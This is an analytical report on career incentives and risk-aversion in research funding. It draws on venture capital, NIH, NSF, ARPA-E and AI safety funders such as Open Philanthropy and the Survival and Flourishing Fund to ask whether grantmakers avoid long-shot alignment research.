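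Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which start-ups the firm would have chosen if it had used each applicant's highest single score instead of the average. The two rules gave different results for 111 start-ups. The firm had invested in 48 of these because of their average scores and turned down the other 63, which had higher top scores.

The 48 consensus choices were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business than the champions' choices. But among the 79 start-ups with a known valuation, the champions' choices reached valuations about 46% higher. Malenko and colleagues would predict this trade-off, though the evidence on valuations is weak and the difference could easily be due to chance.

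The firm gave money and training to the consensus choices but not to the champions' choices, which may explain some of the difference in survival. The higher valuations of the rejected start-ups are more surprising because they lacked that help. Giving a high score is also a weaker commitment than championing a deal, since nobody at the accelerator had to defend a failed investment that they alone had wanted.

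Some enthusiasm had little to do with the start-up's prospects. When judges scored written applications alone, they gave 8–11% higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. This difference disappeared after judges interviewed the founders together and discussed them, although each judge still submitted a separate score. A funder could therefore have its grantmakers discuss a proposal before letting one of them champion it. However, the earlier models suggest that a junior grantmaker may drop a good but unpopular opinion once they know what the others think.

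Fitzgerald and Ray suspect that champion rules suit large, established firms, whose reputations can survive the extra failures. A younger firm may first have to show that it can consistently pick good companies. They didn't test this, but it fits what Gompers found about young firms.

### How far the comparison goes

Sequoia's investors could tell from Google's share price that the company had succeeded, even if they didn't understand search algorithms. A donor to alignment theory may have no comparable measure of success even after ten years.

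Prices also make it easy to judge a whole portfolio. In the $100 million fund, one gain of $196 million outweighs 24 losses of $4 million. A donor who wants to judge grants as a group has to decide how many ordinary papers one important theorem is worth. Even in venture capital, a few results are weak evidence of skill. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 potential deals at one early-stage investor. The investor had some ability to pick better companies, but only 13% of those it backed went on to raise more than $25 million.

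AI safety grantmakers don't get a share of the gain either. The partners in the example would forgo $39.2 million by missing the big winner, while a grantmaker who rejects an equally valuable project may never hear of it again. A successful long shot could still bring a grantmaker more discretion, as in the earlier models, but only if donors recognise the success in time. Many grantmakers presumably care a great deal about the research, which can replace some of the missing incentive.

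Venture capital firms also tolerate failure better than delay. A start-up that needs 20 years to make money is a bad fit for a ten-year fund, however much it might eventually be worth. Some alignment agendas have both a low chance of success and a very long wait for results, and venture capital offers little evidence about how to fund them.

The case for letting a champion decide also depends on the kind of research. In Malenko and colleagues' model, one great strength can make up for several weaknesses. That seems right for an alignment agenda with a brilliant idea but an inexperienced team and a badly written proposal, but no other strength can make up for a fatal error in a proof. If one grantmaker loves a proposal and another reports a mistake in its central argument, the funder should check whether the mistake is real before letting the champion decide.

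## What science agencies show about reviewers and programme officers

Unlike the companies that venture firms back, the basic research that public science agencies fund has no market price, and its value can stay unclear for decades. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most other sciences. Scientists have long complained that both agencies prefer safe projects.

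Even if the complaint is right, reputation is only one possible reason. Reviewers may dislike unusual ideas. An agency that ranks proposals by average score will also reject many that divide its reviewers, even if each reviewer is willing to take risks. Or the officials who control the money may worry that failed grants will damage their standing. Only this worry matches the career concerns in the earlier models.

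In 2022 the economists Chiara Franzoni, Paula Stephan and Reinhilde Veugelers described how the pioneers of mRNA-based drugs had struggled to get support, and suggested why researchers, panels, officials and agencies might be cautious. In an updated review, *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (2025), Franzoni and Veugelers found considerable evidence that unconventional research is at a disadvantage, but called many of the explanations "possible rather than proved".

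### How NIH picks its grants

An NIH proposal goes to a panel of about twenty scientists. Two to five of them study it closely and score it from 1, the best, to 9. After a discussion, the whole panel scores it, and NIH averages the panel's scores. For many years the agency's institutes funded proposals in order of average score until the money ran out. They departed from that order only about 5% of the time, according to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023).

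An official who follows reviewers' rankings has little room to be cautious or bold. NIH officials now have more discretion. Its institutes no longer rely on paylines, the score cut-offs for funding, and their directors decide what to support, according to NIH's *Talking Points for Open Advisory Council Sessions* (2026). WashU's *NIH Priorities in FY2026* (2026) says directors must weigh peer review alongside other considerations. The NIH studies below all describe the older system, in which review panels made most of the funding choices.

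### What happens to ambitious NIH grants

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 cycles of R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. An R01 is the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory, and its holder can compete to renew it for another cycle. About 45% of cycles led to a renewal.

The latest version of the paper defines risk-taking as a scientist's choice, made in advance, to work on something with a wider or less well understood range of outcomes than the alternatives. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't read the renewal proposals, so they inferred that choice from the papers each grant had already produced. The table lists their four measures and the size of each gap as reported in the February 2025 version.

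| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate, riskiest group compared with safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no comparable grant holder was studying | 4.0 points lower |

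The penalty was larger for new investigators. It seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

These are correlations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Some scientists never applied for renewal, though most probably did. A more serious problem is that two of the measures depend on how the research turned out. A grant with one famous paper and several that nobody cited counts as risky, but its holder may just have done uneven work. Pivoting and standing out are better measures of what scientists chose to do because they depend only on what the papers were about. Scientists who changed subject had lower renewal rates by about the same amount whether or not their original proposals had signalled the change.

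The penalty could also be sensible, since scientists may overestimate their riskier projects' chances of success. To test this, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked only at grants that won renewal, and found that patents cited work from the riskier ones more often. They take this as a sign that risky work is held to a higher standard. But this average is limited evidence, because a few very useful projects could raise it even if the risky grants that just missed renewal deserved to be rejected.

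The study shows that something in the process works against ambitious grants, but it doesn't identify what that is. Applicants' decisions, reviewers' opinions, averaging and officials' choices all affect whether a grant continues.

### What reviewers like

Experiments come closer to isolating reviewers' tastes. In one at Harvard Medical School, published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues controlled which reviewers saw which grant proposals. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical keywords that earlier papers had not combined. More novel proposals got worse scores, and the most novel ones accounted for the result, as Franzoni and Veugelers describe. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals in their own field.

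Each reviewer gave a separate score, so neither averaging nor an official's fear of failure can explain that result. But the experimenters controlled who reviewed each proposal, not its quality. If the most novel proposals were also less well worked out, some of the low scores were fair.

Other work suggests that reviewers care more about whether a project will succeed than about how valuable success would be. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, reviewers give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact. A scoring form can have the same effect by accident. Suppose a form asks reviewers to rate impact from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. A reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough may give the project a 2, the same score as a project certain to achieve very little. Anyone who later reads the form won't know that the reviewer saw that chance.

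Discussion among reviewers can add to the problem. In a field experiment published in 2022, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues found that evaluators of novel projects lowered their scores more in response to critical opinions than they raised them in response to favourable ones. This hurts divisive proposals. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4. If the first comes down by two points after hearing the criticism and the second goes up by only one, the average falls from 6 to 5.5, whereas a proposal that both reviewers had scored 6 would have lost nothing.

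Feliciani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. They compared ten years of proposals, which reviewers scored alone before a panel met to pick the winners. The reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score. About 21% of all proposals won. The penalty at this foundation therefore arose in the meeting, not from the reviewers' individual preferences or the averaging of their scores.

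Panel members might be protecting their reputations with one another, as Ben did when he copied Ana, or they might equally be learning about real flaws. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations. Either way, a panel member who visits a few times a year has less to lose from a failed grant than the official whose programme funded it.

### What averaging does

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader tested the averaging rule directly. They asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to act as the official choosing between proposals. Each researcher ranked four real projects for funding, based on their titles and abstracts and thirty invented reviewer scores for each. The experimenters varied the scores so that some projects had similar averages but very different amounts of disagreement.

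NIH's rule ranks projects only by their average score, but the researchers also favoured projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. For example, they would rank a project that got equal numbers of ones and fives, with an average of 3 and a variance of 4, level with a project that every reviewer scored at 2.6. Under NIH's rule, the second project would rank higher because lower scores are better.

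Researchers who knew a project's field best had the strongest preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about. This seems to conflict with the Harvard finding that reviewers are harshest on proposals in their own field, but the tasks differ. A specialist may find many faults in a proposal and still treat a colleague's enthusiasm for it as evidence in its favour.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to scores from their own experiment and two earlier studies. When money was tight, replacing a simple average with the specialists' preferences changed about 10% of funding decisions, and replacing it with the whole sample's preferences changed 5%. So averaging can make an agency more cautious than the scientists who advise it, but most decisions would be the same either way.

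The researchers in the experiment also had no career at stake, since nobody would ask them why a project with eight bad reviews had failed. Their choices show what scientists favour without that worry, so the experiment is a useful baseline for a study of officials but cannot replace one.

In a separate experiment, the researchers chose a set of projects and then learned that their budget had changed. They dropped the more divisive projects when it shrank, but did not add noticeably more of them when it grew. This is less encouraging than the evidence from venture capital, where investors made riskier investments when money was plentiful. A larger budget may stop AI safety funders from cutting controversial work, but may not lead them to look for more of it.

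### NSF officers who could skip peer review

The closest evidence about officials comes from NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), which ran from 1990 to 2006 and let programme officers fund unorthodox ideas without outside review. Grants averaged about $54,000, and applicants wrote only a few pages. According to NSF, an officer needed the division director's agreement.

One early grant went to a researcher who wanted to identify genetic material by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. No refereed paper had suggested using such holes to sequence DNA. The programme officer saw that success could make sequencing far cheaper, and the project helped start a new field of research.

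Officers could spend up to 5% of their budgets on SGER grants, but a 2001 review found that these used only about 0.6% of NSF's operating budget. Wagner and Alexander (2013) concluded in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* that taking risks "may not have been rewarded" inside the agency. This is what the career-concerns models would predict. If a grant recommended by a panel fails, the officer can point to the panel, but an officer who used SGER could point only to the division director's agreement.

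Wagner and Alexander inferred this motive from the unspent money and did not test it. Officers might have left the money alone for other reasons. SGER had no budget of its own, so each grant took money from the officer's regular programme, as Seiken explained in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. Many NSF staff told the evaluators that ordinary peer review already took suitable risks, so they would have seen little need for an alternative. The extra work may also have put officers off. NSF made about 310 of these grants a year and would have needed roughly 2,600 of the same size to reach the 5% limit, most of them after a conversation between the officer and the scientist.

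Wagner and Alexander also thought the scheme succeeded too often for one meant to take risks. They linked more than 10% of its 4,972 grants to transformative results, when a National Academies report had suggested expecting about 3%. But 10% is almost 500 grants, which is a lot of transformative results. The evaluators relied partly on what grant holders and officers told them, and a generous definition of "transformative" could explain the high rate as easily as overly cautious officers could.

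In 2007, NSF replaced Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) with two schemes, one for urgent work and one, called EAGER, for exploratory research. An EAGER grant can now reach $400,000 over two years, according to Monmouth University. NSF has no budget target for transformative research, so an officer can fund none without missing a target. The Good Science Project, which campaigns to reform science funding, wrote that officers underused SGER "for some unknown reason", and the evidence still does not seem to show why.

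### ARPA-E directors who overruled reviewers

The American Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) funds high-risk energy technology. Outside experts review proposals, but a programme director recommends which ones to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

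For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded those with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. If the directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69%, so the directors gave the scores some weight but often departed from them.

The directors leaned toward proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, a proposal was about 14 percentage points more likely to win if the standard deviation of its scores was one point higher on a five-point scale. This result became too uncertain to rely on when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. The directors also favoured proposals with at least one very high score, and this result held up better. A very low score made little difference once the highest score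 was taken into account. In effect, the directors used something like the champion rule from venture capital. They also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", even over others with the same average score.

About three-quarters of the completed projects had led to a paper, a patent application or some commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects that would have been rejected on their average review scores did about as well as the rest. They were an estimated 4 percentage points ahead, with a margin of error from about 10 points behind to 18 points ahead. Projects with a very critical reviewer were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application, so the critics may sometimes have been right.

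These results show that directors could overrule reviewers without an obvious loss of short-term output, but not that they chose better projects. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have achieved, and the agency aims to change how the country produces and uses energy, which could take decades. Papers and patent applications are also the kind of modest results that incremental research produces. Kearney works for an investment firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E has funded, though the data came mainly from the agency's records and from Web of Science, a commercial database of published papers.

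### Why the two agencies' officials behaved differently

Goldstein and Kearney think the way ARPA-E employs its programme directors matters. The directors are technical experts on three-year terms who can't expect a lifelong career at the agency, so they gain nothing there from a long record of safe choices. But short terms can't be the whole explanation, because NSF also borrows some of its programme officers from universities for a few years at a time. The two agencies differed in several other ways as well.

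| | NSF officers using SGER | ARPA-E programme directors |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Running a basic research programme through peer review | Finding technology that could transform energy |
| Appointment | Permanent staff and temporary academics | Three-year terms |
| Outside review | None for these grants | Advice the director can reject |
| An unorthodox grant | An exception to normal practice | Part of the job |

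ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the agency's culture pushed directors to take risks, so a cautious director might look wrong for the job. Concern for reputation would then push directors toward risk. A director who will need another job in three years may also want to be known for one spectacular success, much as a young manager in some of the earlier models acts boldly to look confident.

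Outside review may even have made it easier to fund bold proposals. A director who backed a divisive proposal could usually point to at least one expert who loved it, whereas an NSF officer using SGER had no such expert to point to. For an AI safety funder, this suggests collecting expert opinions without choosing proposals by their average rating.

Comparing agencies can't show how much each of these differences matters. A better test would follow the same officials over time. If fear of losing their positions makes officials cautious, they should choose more divisive proposals once their reappointment is settled, or once they know they are leaving.

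### What researchers choose to propose

A funder can also end up with a cautious portfolio because nearly all the proposals it receives are cautious. If 95% of proposals are incremental and the funder supports a tenth of each kind, its portfolio will be 95% incremental even though the funder favours neither.

Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, suggest why researchers might avoid risk even when no reviewer discourages it. In their model, scientists reward one another with jobs, money and prestige. They can see what a colleague discovers but not how hard the colleague worked or how risky the project was. When a project produces nothing, they can't tell whether a risky attempt failed or the scientist did very little. The community therefore has to reward results to make sure people work, which makes risky projects less attractive.

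An invented example shows how this happens. If a scientist works, a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a discovery worth 1 unit, and a risky project has a 30% chance of producing one worth 3.5 units. The risky project is therefore worth more on average (1.05 units compared with 0.9). A scientist who doesn't work discovers nothing. The public pays the community 100 units of money for each unit of discovery. A scientist's wellbeing is the square root of their pay, minus 3 if they work. The square root means that losing money hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

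The table shows the best the community can do for its members in each case while still giving them a reason to work.

| Project | Can colleagues see effort? | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | 90 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Risky | Yes | 105 | 105 | 7.2 |
| Safe | No | 95 | 41 | 6.4 |
| Risky | No | 261 | 38 | 6.2 |

If colleagues can see effort, they can give the same pay to everyone who works, whether or not their projects succeed. Risky projects then leave everyone better off because they bring in more money. If effort is hidden, scientists have to be paid more for success than for failure. The gap can be fairly small for safe projects, where hard work nearly always succeeds, but it has to be enormous for risky projects, which usually fail even when scientists work hard. Scientists dislike such a large pay gap, so they are better off with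 a system that rewards safe work, even though risky work would produce about 17% more science.

Someone who cared mainly about scientific progress would accept the gap and reward great discoveries lavishly. Gross and Bergstrom argue that scientists won't impose such a system on themselves. Their model assumes all scientists are alike and each attempts only one project. It also leaves out large teams, whose effort everyone can see. A funder also knows more than the wider scientific community. If a grantmaker reads a theorist's working notes every few months, a failed proof attempt need not look like idleness.

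The timing of review may also discourage risky proposals. Journal reviewers judge research after it is done, when a surprising result can impress them, while grant reviewers must judge it beforehand. An earlier model by Gross and Bergstrom, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), showed that judging research in advance can deter scientists from proposing projects their colleagues would consider risky.

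Some evidence suggests that researchers adjust to what they expect funders to want. A quarter of the SGER grant holders in Wagner and Alexander's survey said an extremely important reason for using the scheme was that a review panel would have found their idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted thinking. Franzoni and Veugelers report that young scientists whose applications to the European Research Council failed went on to do less novel research than those who succeeded. They also report that doctoral students on grant-funded projects take fewer risks, and that attitudes to risk formed during training last for at least ten years.

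A shortage of bold proposals can't fully explain why funded research is cautious. In a Swiss programme for ambitious interdisciplinary research, scientists with a taste for novelty were more likely than others to apply but less likely to win. To learn whether it receives too few bold proposals or rejects the ones it gets, an AI safety funder would need to compare its rejected and accepted proposals and ask researchers what they decided not to submit.

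### Evidence against a general bias toward caution

Some results from the same studies don't fit a general preference for safe work. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that risky grants were less likely to be renewed, but grants on newer combinations of topics were more likely to be, by about the same amount. A topic can be new without being risky, as when a scientist applies a reliable method to a recently discovered gene. NIH panels seem to have liked this safe kind of novelty. An AI safety funder could likewise support many fashionable new topics and still avoid risky projects.

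Reviewers' caution can also reflect good judgement. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research showing that scientists' work has less impact the further it moves from their earlier work, so a panel that marks down a biologist's first physics proposal may be making a reasonable forecast. But reviewers' forecasts are not especially good. One analysis of NIH grants found that those with better scores produced more papers and citations, but a later study of the same data found that scores predicted performance only among the very best-rated grants. If reviewers can't reliably rank the remaining proposals, they have little basis for rejecting the divisive ones.

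## What AI safety grantmakers are praised and blamed for

ARPA-E's records let outsiders compare its directors' choices with the reviewers' scores. AI safety funders publish much less about their grantmakers, so most of the evidence comes from the funders' own descriptions of how they work and from their public arguments with people they turned down.

### How Open Philanthropy decided whom to trust

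Holden Karnofsky thought that the need to persuade a donor distorted grantmaking at many foundations. His *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) describes programme officers who need a donor or board to approve each project. The donor knows less than the officer and can't quickly measure how a grant is going. From what Karnofsky had seen, officers often recommended grants they could easily justify instead of those they thought best. He gave no figures, but he was running the field's largest funder and wanted it to avoid this problem.

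Open Philanthropy responded by choosing its officers carefully and then deferring to them. Karnofsky looked for people who would decide as he and Cari Tuna would if they had more time and expertise. He thought the only good way to identify such people was to work with them for a long time.

The funder also experimented with a "50/40/10" rule. If an officer recommended $20 million of grants a year, senior staff would need to understand and support the case for at least $10 million. Another $8 million could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and the last $2 million to grants for which they saw no case. One version from Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky and Tuna as the people to persuade, so Tuna, one of the donors, was judging the officers directly.

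Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that officers needed approval from senior staff, who looked less closely at an officer's grants as they came to trust that officer. The hope was that senior staff would eventually check only a claim or two.

An officer's discretion at Open Philanthropy therefore depended on how good their judgement seemed. But officers earned much of their seniors' trust by arguing well for grants before making them, when nobody could know the results. An officer could win approval for a long shot by explaining why it was worth trying. Senior staff had to find at least 90% of an officer's portfolio plausible, and this rule was harder on an officer whose whole field was obscure mathematics.

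Officers could use even the freest 10% for projects whose appeal senior staff couldn't see, but Toner mentioned basic checks to prevent grants that created risks for Open Philanthropy itself. A project would seldom harm the institution merely by failing.

Each Open Philanthropy grant went through four stages, ending in "evaluation and close", according to its *What “Open” means to us* (2021). There seems to be no public record of how those evaluations affected anyone's pay, promotion or budget. It is unclear how much of the 2017 system survives at Coefficient, where a typical grant now needs only one other person's approval.

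### Budgets that follow a panel's opinion

The Survival and Flourishing Fund links budgets to individual grants much more explicitly. About 40 "Speculators" make quick grants outside its main rounds, from budgets averaging around $500,000. The fund says that Jaan Tallinn or one of its advisers chooses the Speculators.

In the next main round, a panel of recommenders estimates how valuable each of these grants was, compared with the best use of a dollar in that round. Tallinn decides how generously to reward that value, and the fund adjusts each Speculator's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who starts with $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant. The panel values each dollar of it at 66 cents, and Tallinn sets the reward at three times that value, so Alice gets back $99,000. The table extends the example to other ratings.

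| Panel's value for each dollar granted | Added to Alice's budget | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $150,000 |
| 33 cents | about $50,000 | about $200,000 |
| 66 cents | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| $1 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The fund warns that a poorly rated grant can also hurt the Speculator's reputation. This is the clearest case in the field of a grantmaker's discretion growing or shrinking with individual grants. However, the panel gives its opinion in the next annual round, so it can judge most research only by how promising it looks.

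That helps long shots in one way, because a panel that understands a project with a 2% chance of success can still rate it highly, and the Speculator's budget grows without anyone waiting to see if the project works. The reward also rises linearly with the rating, so there is no threshold like the one that favoured the safe grant in the earlier worked example.

A problem arises when the panel may not see a project's value. Suppose Alice expects a study of AI monitors to earn a rating of 60 cents. A theory project has a one in four chance of earning $1 from a panel that understands it, and otherwise earns a rating of zero. A $50,000 grant would add $90,000 to Alice's budget if she gave it to the monitoring study, but an average of $37,500 if she gave it to the theory project. If Alice wants a bigger budget, the monitoring study is the better choice, even if she is sure that the theory project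 matters more.

Speculators like Alice don't have to want a bigger budget, and the fund says they may support things the panel is unlikely to value. Many Speculators also have careers elsewhere. The public list includes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who have little need to protect a reputation as grantmakers.

Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from Habryka's team, used a similar method. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* says the organisers raised or cut evaluators' budgets based on how much value they thought each fast grant had produced. They did this within the same funding round, which was too soon for most research to have produced anything.

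The recommenders on the panel rank applications without knowing how much money they will control, because the donor decides that last. Habryka told Chen that a donor who had planned to give $2 million could read the recommenders' reasoning, find it poor, and give $200,000 or nothing. Zach, a recommender in the 2026 round, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that this favours people who put in more time. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but those who wanted more influence had to do more. Zach thought the fund's choices were moderately good, judging from past rounds and how the process works, not from a count of successful projects.

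### Careers inside a small community

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had run the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, looked up the careers of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders. Only a few had worked for charities outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. None seemed to have made grants there. They had typically done a few years of AI safety research, then helped build the community or run a small organisation, before becoming grantmakers.

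Several of these funders had turned down Green-Lowe's group, so he had a reason to find fault with them, but he sent all five a draft to correct. If he is right about their careers, grantmakers probably depend on a fairly small circle of people for their next job, so the opinions of colleagues and grantees could matter to them almost as much as a manager's.

Green-Lowe also doubted that these grantmakers could learn much from results, because it is hard to tell whether a paper on AI policy made the world safer. He had previously helped run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties, where a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He found nothing like this in AI safety. When Open Philanthropy rejected his group, it praised the group's policy ideas and expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", but gave no scores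 or measurements.

The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications. One manager investigated each application and rated it from −5 to +5, others could add ratings, and the fund approved projects whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. These ratings were forecasts of how grants would turn out, and the fund was less thorough about checking the results. In 2023 a manager who writes as Linch admitted that the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this. Without better tracking, a fund can't consistently reward or punish its managers for how their grants turn out.

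Linch was replying to a potential donor who claimed to be ready to give $300,000 to $400,000 that day. The donor held back because they suspected that AI safety money speeds up AI development, and they disliked the connections some people at the fund had with Anthropic. This is only one person's explanation, but it is an example of a donor withholding money because grants might do harm, without complaining that the research had failed.

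### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

Open Philanthropy lost much more discretion in 2024, when Alexander Berger announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. By default, Good Ventures would also stop expanding into new causes for the time being. For example, it did not plan to fund work that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and said his staff would face more constraints on what they could fund.

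Moskovitz discussed the decision at length with critics online. He objected when they reduced it to "PR risk", because controversial grants also took up his energy and attention, caused him stress and reduced his political influence. In 2019, for example, his foundation gave money to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still held the grant against him, and a public statement did little to change their minds. He concluded that letting someone else choose the grants would not protect a donor from blame for them.

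He also said he no longer deferred to other people's choices because he had "disagreed with the specific outcomes on too many occasions to trust by default". At first he had tried to remove only the problem grants, but he couldn't tell in advance which ones would lead to outcomes he disliked. He added that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to solve this for him.

This is the best public evidence that a major AI safety donor has reduced a funder's discretion because of how particular grants turned out. But Moskovitz's concerns had little to do with whether research succeeded, and a failed attempt to prove a theorem wouldn't raise them. He didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed, and he lacked conviction about some of the causes, such as helping insects before chickens and pigs.

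The restrictions later eased. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, judging these case by case.

### Habryka and Muehlhauser disagree

Oliver Habryka thinks the withdrawal was part of a wider change. In a podcast interview, he claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a good project with little reputational risk could still fail to get money unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

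The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they read out at the end. Habryka has a stake in the dispute, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of his organisation's work except LessWrong. In an earlier written version of his criticism, he called his account partly speculative, because people managing their reputations have reasons to hide that they are doing so.

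If Habryka is right, the staff were more cautious on Moskovitz's behalf than he was himself. Moskovitz might have accepted a slightly awkward grant after a ten-minute conversation, but an officer who didn't expect to get that conversation would not propose it. Karnofsky described a similar problem in 2017, though it concerned failure rather than embarrassment.

Soon after the 2024 American election, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote that most guesses he had heard about why the funder rejected particular projects were wrong. He said it often turned down work it considered good, either because another funder was a better fit or because it had other priorities that quarter. It had also funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on a fundamental question, such as whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

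Muehlhauser confirmed part of the criticism, saying that Good Ventures had called itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He denied Habryka's claim that it avoided everything "even slightly right of center", and said his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. His team advised more than 20 such donors on catastrophic risks, and he thought good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka replied that those donors reject most of the recommendations, and that Good Ventures still supplied around 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that figure was wrong, particularly for his own team.

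They agree that a donor's political preferences ruled out some grants, but disagree about how many. Neither offers much evidence about technical research. One participant in the debate suggested a simpler reason for Open Philanthropy's small range of technical grants. Its website listed only two people making them, and two people can miss many good projects even if fear plays no part in their decisions.

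Another critic thought people around Open Philanthropy were much readier to condemn action than inaction, which would favour caution of every kind. The same critic praised the funder for supporting people in AI safety before the subject was popular. That praise was for an early bet on a whole field, and it came after the field had grown.

### Blame for the Helena grant

People can blame a funder for a grant before it has produced any results, as they did with Open Philanthropy's grant to Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems. Many commenters thought the grant was obviously bad. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff responded, and one defender summarised the case as "a grant with a low probability of a big win".

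The defender had no inside knowledge but guessed that the grant was meant to attract more money for reducing existential risks. If so, the defender argued, anyone who called the grant obviously bad would need to be about 90% sure that it wouldn't bring in $5 million. The defender withdrew this argument after someone pointed out that critics might object to the grant on principle, whatever its chances of raising money.

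Others accepted betting on long odds but wanted to know what the big win would be and why Helena was well placed to achieve it. One person was willing to assume Open Philanthropy had good reasons for keeping quiet. For more worrying cases, this person suggested that a few independent people could read the reasons in confidence and say publicly whether the grant seemed reasonable.

Saying that a grant will probably fail is a weak defence if observers can't tell what success would look like, as is often true in alignment theory. But Helena wasn't doing alignment research, and the people who complained about its grant didn't control anyone's budget at Open Philanthropy. There is no public sign that any staff member lost discretion over grantmaking because of it.

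### Grants that legal and reputational worries stopped

Linch wrote that legal or public-relations concerns had blocked a small number of grants that Linch liked at the Long-Term Future Fund. For the most promising of these, one of the fund's managers tried to find the applicant another funder. These cases sound rarer than the constraints the fund's last leader described, but both accounts could be right, because they date from different years and Linch counted only grants that Linch liked.

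Habryka has made similar complaints about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose process he helped to design. He told Chen that the fund permanently bans applicants who do anything resembling advocacy of violence, even if they only tell a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He thought such rules discouraged people from speaking freely and gave their opponents an easy way to get them into trouble. He also said that the fund's decision to stop fast grants to advocacy groups surprised about 25 organisations that had expected the money.

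Zach made a milder complaint about the advocacy policy, saying that it wasted evaluators' time, confused applicants and might exclude good projects. Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the fund, replied with corrections on other points, noting for example that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Ethan did not discuss the policy. A second recommender agreed with Zach but held back a further concern because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September.

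A funder may have good reasons for rules like these, since advocacy can create legal problems and few donors want any connection with violence. But the rules exclude some grants regardless of their expected value, which limits what a Speculator or recommender can fund.

### Embarrassing grants and failed grants

Coefficient's grant for a Fields medallist's institute could easily fail without embarrassing anyone. The table gives an example of each combination of the two risks.

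| | Little risk of embarrassment | High risk of embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to produce a result** | Measuring how often an AI monitor makes mistakes | A policy campaign by a controversial group |
| **Likely to fail** | A search for an alignment proof at a university | The same search by someone with controversial associates |

Fear of embarrassment pushes funders away from the right-hand column, and fear of technical failure pushes them away from the bottom row. Good Ventures' withdrawal and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules are evidence of the first fear, but neither shows that a funder would avoid an obscure mathematical agenda. A funder that worried only about embarrassment might even like such work.

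Public disputes are also poor evidence of whether grantmakers fear technical failure. An embarrassing grant usually attracts attention, but hardly anyone outside the field notices when a proof attempt fails. If a manager thought less of a grantmaker because of that failure, the evidence would be in a private performance review. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that overseers tolerate failed research. Karnofsky's remark about officers choosing grants they can easily justify is still the most direct statement of the problem from a leading AI safety funder, but he was describing what he had seen of foundations in general.

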